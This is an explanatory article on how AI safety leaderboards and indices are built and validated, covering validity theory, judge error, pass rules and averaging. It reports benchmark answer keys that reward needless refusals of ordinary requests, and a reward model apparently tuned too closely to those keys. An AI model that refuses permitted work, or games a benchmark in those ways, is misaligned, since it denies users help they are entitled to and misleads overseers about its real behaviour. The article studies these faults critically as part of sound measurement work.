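# How headline AI safety scores and benchmark indices are built and validated

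## What a headline safety score claims to measure

An AI safety score is a number or letter grade that sums up how an AI system, or the company behind it, performs on a set of safety tests or judgements. Most such scores concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages each model's results on several safety tests. The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, publishes letter grades that a panel of experts gives to companies. Such scores can matter in law as well as in marketing. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

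For over a century, psychologists and educational testers have studied what a reader may conclude from a test score, mostly with intelligence tests and school examinations. Much of the vocabulary for interpreting headline safety scores comes from them.

### From a response to a number

A safety benchmark is made up of *items*, each a single test prompt or task, such as a request for help with forging a prescription. The model responds to each item, and a *judge*, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether the response passes. The share of responses that pass on one benchmark is a *component score*. A formula combines the component scores into the *headline score*, which the publisher reports. When the score is for a company, the components are often indicators such as whether the firm has a published safety policy, and human graders do the judging.

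Take two invented models, X and Y, on a leaderboard with three components.

| Component | Items | What counts as a pass | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 | a refusal | 190 (0.95) | 160 (0.80) |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 100 | a helpful answer | 80 (0.80) | 98 (0.98) |
| Questions that invite a stereotype | 100 | an answer without the stereotype | 85 (0.85) | 85 (0.85) |

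The plain average puts Y ahead, 0.877 to 0.867. If the publisher counts harmful requests twice, X leads 0.89 to 0.86, although neither model's responses have changed. Each step also discards information. A reader can't tell from Y's 0.877 that Y failed to refuse 40 of the 200 harmful requests.

### Three claims on one number

A reader who sees that model Y scored higher than model X might conclude that Y did better on these tests or, going further, that Y has more of a property called safety or will behave more safely once people use it. These are different claims, and the same evidence does not support all three.

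Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish the measurement (the raw value), the evaluation (what the value means in context) and the claim (what someone asserts on that basis). A claim may be about a *criterion*, which observers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook, or about a *construct*, an abstract attribute such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, which observers can only infer. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Their safety example is a count of harmful replies to requests for high-stakes medical advice. The count may be informative about the model in that domain, but a claim that the model is ready for real clinics depends on whether the test captured the range of possible harms and matched medical standards.

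A claim about test results is the easiest to support. Read strictly, it covers only these 400 items on the day of the test, so arithmetic is enough to verify it if the judge's verdicts are right. But almost everyone takes "harmful requests" to mean harmful requests in general. To support that broader claim, the publisher needs evidence that the items cover the subject and that the result would hold up with other wordings and in other settings.

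A claim about an attribute needs evidence of construct validity, which means evidence that the attribute, rather than something else, accounts for the scores.

A claim about behaviour in use concerns a different criterion, such as the rate of harmful replies across a month of real conversations. The most direct evidence comes from scoring several models, following them into use, and checking whether the higher scorers cause less harm. A publisher could also argue from the score to an attribute and from the attribute to behaviour, but both steps would need support. Salaudeen and colleagues take from earlier work in education the point that a test can be good enough for prediction even while people dispute what it measures, so the behaviour claim can stand without the attribute claim. A score can also reflect a real attribute without predicting behaviour in use. For example, a model may have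 a firm tendency to refuse harmful requests in conversation and still do damage when someone gives it access to email and a bank account, a setting the test didn't cover.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*Reliability* is the consistency of a score when the measurement is repeated under similar conditions. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* describes classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, O = T + E, and a test is reliable when the error is small relative to the real differences between test-takers. Y's lead over X, for example, is 0.010. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool and the two models' results are independent, the standard error of that gap (its typical size from chance alone) is about 0.024, so a fresh set of items could easily put X in front.

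A reliable score can still be wrong. A judge that counts every reply containing "sorry" as a refusal will score the same reply the same way every time, but it will also count a reply that apologises and then explains how to forge a prescription.

A score has *content validity* if its items cover the relevant cases. A "harmful requests" component that covers only weapons, and omits fraud and stalking, does not. The score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, so two teams that independently write tests of harmful requests should rank models in roughly the same order. It has *discriminant validity* if it distinguishes that construct from others that should be separate. If scores on harmful requests rise with scores on mathematics, the test may be measuring general ability. It has *predictive validity* if it predicts later outcomes, as when models with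 higher scores at release produce fewer harmful replies over the following year.

These checks require scores that vary between models. Salaudeen and colleagues list restricted range as one of the risks, because real relationships become hard to detect when all scores lie close together. If every current model refuses 98 to 100% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, which testers call *saturation*, researchers can learn very little from it about convergence or prediction, however good its items are.

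### Two accounts of construct validity

There are at least two serious views of what it takes for a test to measure a construct, and they differ on what to examine to decide whether it does.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the fluid expand. On this account, a validation study should examine how the attribute affects the score rather than how the attribute correlates with other attributes.

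For the harmful-requests component to meet this definition, the models must have some stable tendency to refuse, that tendency must produce the refusals, and the judge must recognise them. Suppose that model X scores well because its developer has placed a keyword filter in front of it, while model Y scores badly because the judge scoring Y misreads long answers. The difference in scores then comes from the filter and the judge's errors rather than from the models' tendency to refuse. Agreement with a second benchmark that shares both flaws would not show that the scores measure this tendency.

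The argument-based approach, which Kane (2013) set out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, starts from the claim. State what the score is supposed to show and what people will do with it, list the assumptions on the way, and test them. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, gives four inferences. For a safety score they run roughly as follows:

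- Scoring: the judge's verdict is a fair record of the response.
- Generalisation: the items passed and failed represent how the model does across the whole test domain.
- Extrapolation: performance on the test reflects performance in the world.
- Implications: the score is a sound basis for a decision, such as whether a hospital should buy the model.

If an argument is sound in its scoring and generalisation steps but fails at extrapolation, it supports the claim about test results but not the claim about behaviour.

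Salaudeen and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI benchmarks, though they acknowledge that others, such as Borsboom, disagree with it. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find fair support for the claim that a model which does well can answer questions of that kind. They find poor support for the claim that it can reason generally, partly because nobody had shown that GPQA scores reflect reasoning rather than knowledge or memorised answers. They describe their ratings as subjective and used only the evidence in GPQA's own paper. The case still shows that the same accuracy figure can be sound evidence for one claim but not for another.

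The argument-based approach is more practical for claims about test results and behaviour, because neither kind of claim requires a theory of what goes on inside the model. But it only works on claims that somebody has stated, and a publisher who prints "safety: 0.877" has stated very little. For claims about an attribute, the causal definition adds a requirement that correlations alone can't establish, which is that differences in the attribute cause differences in the score.

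Correlations are more informative when a theory predicts which ones to expect. Psychologists call such a theory a *nomological network*, a map of how constructs relate to each other and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues consider an explicit network for AI constructs vital and say it is missing. Psychology has also struggled to develop such networks. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, suggests that "nomological sketchwork" would be a better name for what psychologists have.

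### Does the trait produce the components, or do the components make the total?

A headline score combines several measurements, and there are two ways to understand the combination. In *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) distinguish them by whether the construct influences its measures or the measures influence the construct.

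In a *reflective* measure the construct causes the components. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, write the score of model *i* on component *p* as

$$y_{pi} = \alpha_p + \lambda_p \eta_i + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's level of the unobserved trait, $\lambda_p$ is how strongly component *p* responds to it, $\alpha_p$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is error. Because the same $\eta$ appears in every equation, the components should move together. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of components 1 and 2 is $\lambda_1 \lambda_2$ times the variance of the trait, which is positive whenever both components respond to the trait in the same direction. Factor analysis and item response theory (statistical models that estimate a trait from patterns of passes and failures) normally start from this assumption.

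In a *formative* index the components define the total:

$$C_i = w_0 + w_1 x_{1i} + w_2 x_{2i} + w_3 x_{3i}$$

The total has no error term because it is defined as whatever the formula yields. Bollen and Bauldry call components of this kind composite indicators. They distinguish these from causal indicators, which share one concept and influence a trait without fully determining it. The components of a composite may correlate positively, negatively or not at all.

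Stenner, Stone and Burdick (2009), in *Indexing vs. Measuring*, illustrate the difference with a consumer price index and a thermometer. Removing all electronic goods from the basket changes what the index is an index of, whereas a thermometer still measures temperature if its mercury is replaced with another suitable fluid. By the same test, a leaderboard publisher is treating its score as reflective if it could swap its harmful-requests benchmark for another team's and expect to be measuring the same thing.

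Bollen and Bauldry recommend imagining a change in the trait and asking whether every component would change with it. If a developer makes model Y more inclined to refuse, its score on harmful requests rises, its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous falls, and its stereotype score has no obvious reason to change. The trait behind this leaderboard therefore cannot be a general inclination to refuse. It might be the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, at least for the first two components, since improving that ability would raise both scores.

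The formative reading avoids this difficulty, but it requires someone to defend the weights, even if they are equal. A price index can take its weights from household spending. No comparable record exists for safety, so a publisher might weight components by the severity of the harm, by how often users make such requests, or by how well each component predicts incidents. These choices can produce different rankings, as X and Y showed. Bollen and Bauldry add that weights fitted to predict one outcome will generally change when the outcome changes.

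Some methodologists object to formative measurement altogether. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) defend a version of it in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition of measurement, a purely formative total does not measure an attribute, because it causes none of its components. It may still be a useful summary, like a price index.

### Objections that reach only one reading

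If the three components barely correlated across fifty models, that would seriously undermine the claim that their average measures one trait. It would not be a problem for a publisher who presents the average as an index, since a price index doesn't require bread and petrol prices to rise together.

If a modest change of weights reverses the ranking, that undermines an index, because its weights are part of its definition. A reflective score is less vulnerable to this criticism, because if one trait drives all the components, most sensible weightings will give similar rankings. If the rankings do reverse, the components disagree, which is also evidence against a single trait. An index of harmful behaviour that omits fraud measures something narrower, whereas a reflective measure can lose a component and still estimate the same trait, though less precisely.

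High correlations among components don't prove the reflective reading. Edwards and Bagozzi warn that formative components may happen to correlate in the same pattern that a common trait would produce. Stenner and colleagues give the example of the Functional Independence Measure, which rates patients on everyday functions such as climbing stairs. Its data fit the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory, reasonably well. But Stenner and colleagues class the score as an index, because restoring a patient's ability to walk and bathe is what makes the patient more independent. Safety components could also correlate without a shared disposition causing it. If some developers train their models against every well-known benchmark and others against none, the components will rise and fall together across models.

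Publishers and readers can also switch from one reading to the other. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines a company score built from six word counts. The paper fits reflective models to test what users of the index assume, and cautions that results about the underlying trait do not necessarily apply to the published total. Likewise, a safety average may still be a good index if a test for a single underlying trait fails, and justifying its weights does not show that such a trait exists.

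Under either reading, a score may not predict how a model behaves in use. Stenner and colleagues note that an index may correlate more strongly with an unintended criterion than with the intended one. For example, a safety index might predict how often a model annoys users with needless refusals better than how often it does harm.

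## How model responses become a component score

A benchmark's builder makes choices at every step, from selecting the items to averaging the results, so two careful teams can produce quite different component scores for the same model.

### Choosing the items

The language of the prompts can determine whether a model looks safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated 305 of 314 English responses safe (97%) but only 88 of 311 Swahili responses (28%). An English-only benchmark would therefore have given the model a safety score of about 97%.

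*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how builders usually make such choices. The review started from 46,114 papers at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a small language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the review's counts are approximate.

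About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The paper reports that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some items from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Elsewhere it gives 38.2% for reuse of benchmarks and exams together, which is inconsistent with the 42.6%, so the rate of reuse can only be stated as about two in five. A model may have seen reused items during training, and any flaws in those items carry over to the new benchmark. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the review describes language-model testing in general more than safety testing.

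### Running the model

The same model can score differently on the same items under different settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions from the previous section. The mean score was 55%, plus or minus 3 points, compared with a claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words).

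Settings affect safety results as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, compares responses on claude.ai with responses through the programming interface. The website adds safety instructions in a system prompt (text placed before each conversation), and the model handled harmful requests better with them. A benchmark that sends bare prompts scores the model without those instructions, which suits some readers but not others.

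### Kinds of judge

The simplest way to score a response is to have a program look for a string of text. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items, 17.1% used language-model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Matching works well when there is one right answer and the model writes it in the expected form. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives credit only if the response contains "Answer:" and a letter. Three models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their scores partly measure formatting. String matching is even riskier for safety items, because a reply can apologise and still comply with the request.

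A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort responses into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a common one. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals over several turns of conversation), compared Llama Guard and a GPT judge with human verdicts. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The GPT judge made far fewer of these mistakes but agreed with people less often overall, especially on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3, two of the five models tested. A judge that is less accurate on some models than on others can change their order on a leaderboard, even if its average error is small.

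A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written grading instructions. Recent checks against human labels often find agreement of around 90%, but judges with similar agreement rates can make different kinds of errors. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its panel of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts and found 89.0% agreement. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that take audio input, reports 90.8% agreement on 500 responses, but its judge mostly erred in the other direction, with 43 false alarms and only 3 missed unsafe responses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous. The judge therefore rated 45%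 of the 500 responses unsafe, compared with 37% for people.

Two judges with nearly the same agreement rate can shift a safety score in opposite directions. This is why *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) splits the errors of each jailbreak classifier it tests into false positives and false negatives.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a share *t* of responses are truly harmful, the judge misses a share *m* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the published harmful rate is

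$$t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

With the *AI Security Leaderboard*'s error rates, a true rate of 40% is measured as 32%, and a true rate of 5% as 6%. These errors shrink every gap between models by about a quarter, even if the judge treats all models alike. The evaluators also missed more of the real jailbreaks in biology (33%) than in cybersecurity (11.4%), so a model whose weakness is biology would look safer than one equally weak in cybersecurity.

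Other checks find that a judge's accuracy depends on the subject and on the question it is given. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers agreed with their judge on 91% of 80 verdicts about whether a response was unsafe, but on only 79% of 104 verdicts about whether the model had refused a harmless request. They deliberately picked hard cases, so both figures probably understate agreement on typical cases. Still, if the pattern is general, over-refusal scores are noisier than harmful-request scores, and a leaderboard that averages the two hides the difference.

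Adding judges doesn't necessarily make a score more reliable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) took the majority verdict of three language models, two of them small (4 and 8 billion parameters). On about 280,000 responses across fifteen benchmarks, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. If every verdict were yes or no, three judges guessing by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so the disagreement isn't visible in the final score.

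All these checks rely on labels from human judges, who also make mistakes. The labellers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* were experts in attacking models, not in biology or chemistry, so some of the biology "misses" could be the labellers' errors. The team also rechecked, blind, every case where people and evaluators disagreed. Rechecking only the disagreements is a sensible way to save effort, but it can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecks the cases where both were wrong.

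### When the answer key is wrong

A judge can also apply the key correctly and still produce a wrong score, because the key itself is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such errors in 20,986 multiple-choice and preference items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They model the probability that a model's answer matches the key as

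$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor *c* is roughly the chance of matching the answer key by luck, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely able model matches it.

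Stronger models match the answer key more often on a sound item, with a ceiling close to 1, but they should match it less often if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second, falling curve fits better.

Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could fit. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Among the 200 strongest flags, 95% were mislabelled, excluding items where either answer was defensible. Most of these verdicts came from GPT-5.4, a language model that compared the arguments strong models gave for each answer. It might make the same mistakes as those models, although Land and Bikel also reviewed the stronger flags by hand. The method can fail on very hard questions, when strong models choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land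 and Bikel describe its output as a list of items to review, not a set of corrections.

Several safety items had answer keys that rewarded over-refusal. In one, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the key marks a flat refusal as better than a usable draft with a note that the model isn't a lawyer. In another, the key marks refusing to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds as the better response. Every mislabelled item found by hand in the safety part of RewardBench, one of the seven benchmarks, rewarded over-refusal in this way.

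These items come from benchmarks that test judges. Each shows a request with two or more responses, and the key records which is better. The errors therefore don't directly lower any chatbot's safety score. But a team that picks its judge by such a benchmark slightly selects for one that rates needless refusals too highly. One reward model (a model trained to score responses), Skywork-Reward V2, matched the flagged keys 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. Land and Bikel suspect that it was trained on the items or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they could not check its training data.

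### The pass rule

Once every response has a verdict, the tester has to decide which verdicts count as a pass. This choice can change the score a lot. GPT-4o labelled 88 of the Swahili responses safe, 129 unsafe and 94 "invalid", meaning neither. If invalid responses count as failures, the tested model's safe rate is 28%. If they are dropped, it is 41%, and if they count as passes, it is 59%. Each rule is defensible. A garbled reply does no harm, but it is also no evidence that the model would refuse if its Swahili were better.

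Pass rules also differ in how many replies they check per item. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful reply each time it receives a given request. If the rule checks one reply per item, the model scores about 95%. If the rule fails the item when any of ten independent replies is harmful, the model scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The first rule is closer to the situation of an ordinary user, and the second to that of an attacker who can keep trying.

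### Averaging, and how precise the average is

Even a plain average requires choosing whether to average over items or over categories. Suppose a component has 300 items on fraud, of which the model passes 180, and 100 on weapons, of which it passes 88. Pooling all the items gives 268 out of 400, or 67%. Averaging the two category rates, 60% and 88%, gives 74%. The pooled figure is lower because it gives more weight to categories with more items, in this case fraud.

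The pooled 67% also has a margin of error. If the 400 items are independent random draws from a large pool of possible items, the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. A 95% interval is roughly twice that on either side, from 62% to 72%. Differences of a point or two between models on such a test could easily be chance. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random, so for most of the others this formula is an optimistic approximation.

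Related items make it more optimistic still. Suppose the 400 items are really 80 requests, each in five wordings. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new requests would. The usual correction in survey statistics multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.1 points. With a correlation of 1 it is 5.3 points, exactly as if there were only 80 items.

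Repeated runs help, but less than people might expect. Running the model ten times on each item averages out the randomness in its replies, but the items are still the same 400. If half of the variance in the results comes from differences between items and half from randomness within them, ten runs reduce the standard error from 2.4 to about 1.7 points. Treating the 4,000 results as independent would give 0.7, which is far too confident. (For someone who cares only about these 400 items and not about the pool behind them, the right figure is lower, about 0.5.)

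None of this covers judge error. More items and more runs narrow the interval around whatever the judge tends to report, including its bias.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, introduced BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on these concerns. They reviewed the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 measures that reduce the risk. The failures fall into five categories: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

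Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and an assumed likelihood of 1. Their product is the risk, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, if developers can run a test as often as they like, they can tune their models to it. McGregor and colleagues give this failure a severity of 0.8, and they cut its likelihood by 70% for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that restricts evaluation on demand. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns nothing. WinoGrande does slightly better on a different failure, in which developers build the benchmark's judge into the product under test, because its judge is only a list of correct answers.

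All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk under at least one heading. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page lists average scores from 0.115 to 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only two benchmarks score above 0.5.

BenchRisk is a formative index, as defined in the previous section, weighted by expert estimates of severity. When five of its researchers separately scored one benchmark, their agreement (kappa) was 0.53, about the same as among the reviewers for Bean and colleagues. BenchRisk also gives benchmarks credit for documented precautions, which are not evidence that fewer users were misled. I would trust it more as a checklist than as a ranking.

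### A developer's own audit score

Some components start from descriptions of scenarios instead of a fixed list of prompts. Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, was tested on about 1,150 of these descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model uses a description to probe the model under test. It can play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then reads the transcripts and scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, on a scale that goes up to 10.

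One of those dimensions is "misaligned behavior", a catch-all that covers both helping people with misuse and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. It is scored directly rather than by summing the narrower dimensions. Two investigators each pursue every scenario, for about 2,300 investigations per model. The published figure is the average score across these investigations, with a 95% confidence interval. The interval would be too narrow if it treated the investigations as independent, because they come in pairs that share a scenario.

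The score is an average with no pass rule, so it can hide a rare bad result. A model that scores 1 in nine investigations out of ten and 10 in the tenth averages 1.9. A model that scores 2 every time averages 2.0 and looks worse, although many people would rather deploy it.

Anthropic's main check was to run the audit with both a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards and Mythos Preview itself as investigator and judge. The detailed findings changed, but no metric showed Mythos Preview significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better under the other. Anthropic also saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This is useful evidence about reliability, but both investigators are Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, argues that agreement among evaluators largely from one family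 may reflect shared assumptions.

A separate comparison in the Mythos Preview card uses Petri, Anthropic's public version of the audit, to run 362 investigations per model. It averages the scores of three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored best or close to best on the safety measures. Judges from different companies are less likely to share a bias, but all three could still make the same mistake, which only a comparison with careful human verdicts would reveal.

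Anthropic points out that the choice of items biases the scores. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier Mythos Preview behaved badly, so a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look better than it should. Anthropic expects the effect to be small and mainly to favour an older model, Sonnet 4.6. In July 2026, it still relied on the audit's scores when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date.

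## How component scores are weighted and averaged

Suppose a leaderboard has these component scores for two models.

| Component | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both columns average 0.70. After testing, the publisher still has to convert the scores to a common scale, weight them and choose a kind of average. Depending on those choices, the published leaderboard could show a tie, A first or B first.

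The standard guide to weighting and averaging component scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook deals with country rankings, such as indices of technological progress, but the arithmetic is the same for language models. It treats normalisation, weighting and aggregation as separate decisions that each need a reason, and advises builders to check how much the ranking depends on them.

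### Putting components on one scale

Component scores often come in different units. A refusal rate is a proportion, while a rating from head-to-head comparisons might be 1,450. Components can also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. A lower rate of harmful replies is better, so a publisher who wants higher scores to mean safer models replaces each rate *x* with 1 − *x*.

The most common method is min-max rescaling,

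$$x' = \frac{x - L}{U - L}$$

where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values on the scale. If the publisher fixes them in advance, for example at no items passed and all items passed, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. For a multiple-choice test with four options, 0.25 is a reasonable *L*, since guessing earns that much.

Some publishers take *L* and *U* from the best and worst models tested so far. Adding a new model can then change every score, and the rescaling also changes each component's effective weight. Suppose refusal scores on the leaderboard range from 0.70 to 1.00, and scores on harmless requests from 0.40 to 1.00. A's 0.15 lead on refusal becomes 0.50 and B's 0.15 lead on harmless requests becomes 0.25, so A now ranks first even though the stated weights are still equal.

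Standardised scores, or z-scores, subtract the average of all models and divide by their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Standardising gives every component the same spread, which is a problem when one of them is saturated. If all models pass between 98% and 100% of 400 items, a model that passes 99% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Much of the difference between models could therefore be chance, but standardising makes it count as much as the real differences on other tests.

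Ranks avoid the problem of units but discard the size of each gap, so a lead of 0.15 and a lead of 0.001 both count as one place.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, need different treatment because they have no natural zero or maximum. They are estimates from pairwise comparisons, and on the usual scale a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, converts an Elo rating *R* from one of its tests into a score between 0 and 1:

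$$s = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{R-500}{2000}\right)\right)$$

The outer functions convert every rating below 500 to 0 and every rating above 2,500 to 1. The company anchors the scale by assigning OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, a rating of 1,000, which converts to 0.25.

Elo ratings also change as new opponents join, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating in its index when it adds the model. This keeps old scores stable, but models added months apart were rated against different pools of opponents. Freezing also makes the total harder to reproduce. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who publishes category profiles of models based on the index, warns that their average can differ from the official total because the Elo on the company's website can change after the freeze.

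### Arithmetic and geometric means

The weighted arithmetic mean of *K* components is

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k x_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

In a weighted arithmetic average, a gain on one component can fully offset a loss on another. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre stress that the weights are trade-off rates between components, although most people read them as measures of importance. A publisher that uses equal weights accepts that a one-point gain in answering harmless requests offsets a one-point loss in refusing harmful ones, even for a model that already refuses very few harmful requests.

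The geometric mean multiplies the components instead:

$$G = \prod_{k=1}^{K} x_k^{\,w_k}$$

For the two models with equal weights,

$$G_A = (0.95 \times 0.55 \times 0.60)^{1/3} = 0.679$$

$$G_B = (0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.60)^{1/3} = 0.695$$

B now leads because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes, which favours models without a very weak component. For A, one extra point on harmless requests raises the mean about as much as 1.7 extra points on harmful ones, because its score on harmful requests (0.95) is about 1.7 times its score on harmless ones (0.55).

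The geometric mean is attractive for safety scores because a publisher may not want excellent truthfulness to hide a terrible refusal rate. But it needs a meaningful zero, so it can't be used with z-scores, half of which are usually negative. The ranking can also depend on whether the components are pass rates or failure rates. A's failure rates are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40, with a geometric mean of 0.208. B's are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, with a geometric mean of 0.288. A therefore leads on failure rates, although B leads on pass rates. Two publishers could print opposite rankings using the same responses, weights and kind of average. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, since the average failure rate is always one minus the average pass rate.

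### When one failure zeroes the result

A publisher who considers some failures unacceptable can set the score to zero when they occur. AutomationBench-AA, a test in which models automate office work across several simulated apps, does this for each task. A task has objectives that the model should complete and guardrails that it must not break. If the model completes a share $o_t$ of the objectives on task *t*, its score for that task is

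$$s_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it breaks any guardrail} \\ o_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The component score is the average score over 657 tasks. When Artificial Analysis added the test to its index in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%. It completed every objective without breaking a guardrail on only 41.6% of tasks, so its score would have been 27 points lower without partial credit.

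Scoring without partial credit is severe when tasks have many criteria. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of its criteria. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass a task with 13 criteria only about half the time.

Instead of zeroing one task, a publisher could zero the whole headline score. If it did this to any model that refuses fewer than 90% of harmful requests, A would keep its 0.70 and B would drop to 0. If the rule were to answer at least 60% of harmless requests, A would drop to 0 and B would not. Such a cut-off also magnifies the effect of chance. On a 200-item test, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a model near the threshold could score 0.70 or 0 depending on which items the builder chose.

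### Mean win rates

A publisher can avoid choosing a common scale by counting wins. For each component, it computes the share of the other models that a given model beats, and then averages those shares. With *n* models and *K* components, model *i*'s mean win rate is

$$W_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{1}[x_{ik} > x_{jk}]$$

where the last term is 1 if model *i* beats model *j* on component *k* and 0 otherwise. (A common convention counts ties as half.) Earlier general-purpose leaderboards in Stanford's HELM series used this method.

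The trouble is that a model's win rate depends on its competitors. Here is an example with five tests and three new models.

| Test | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
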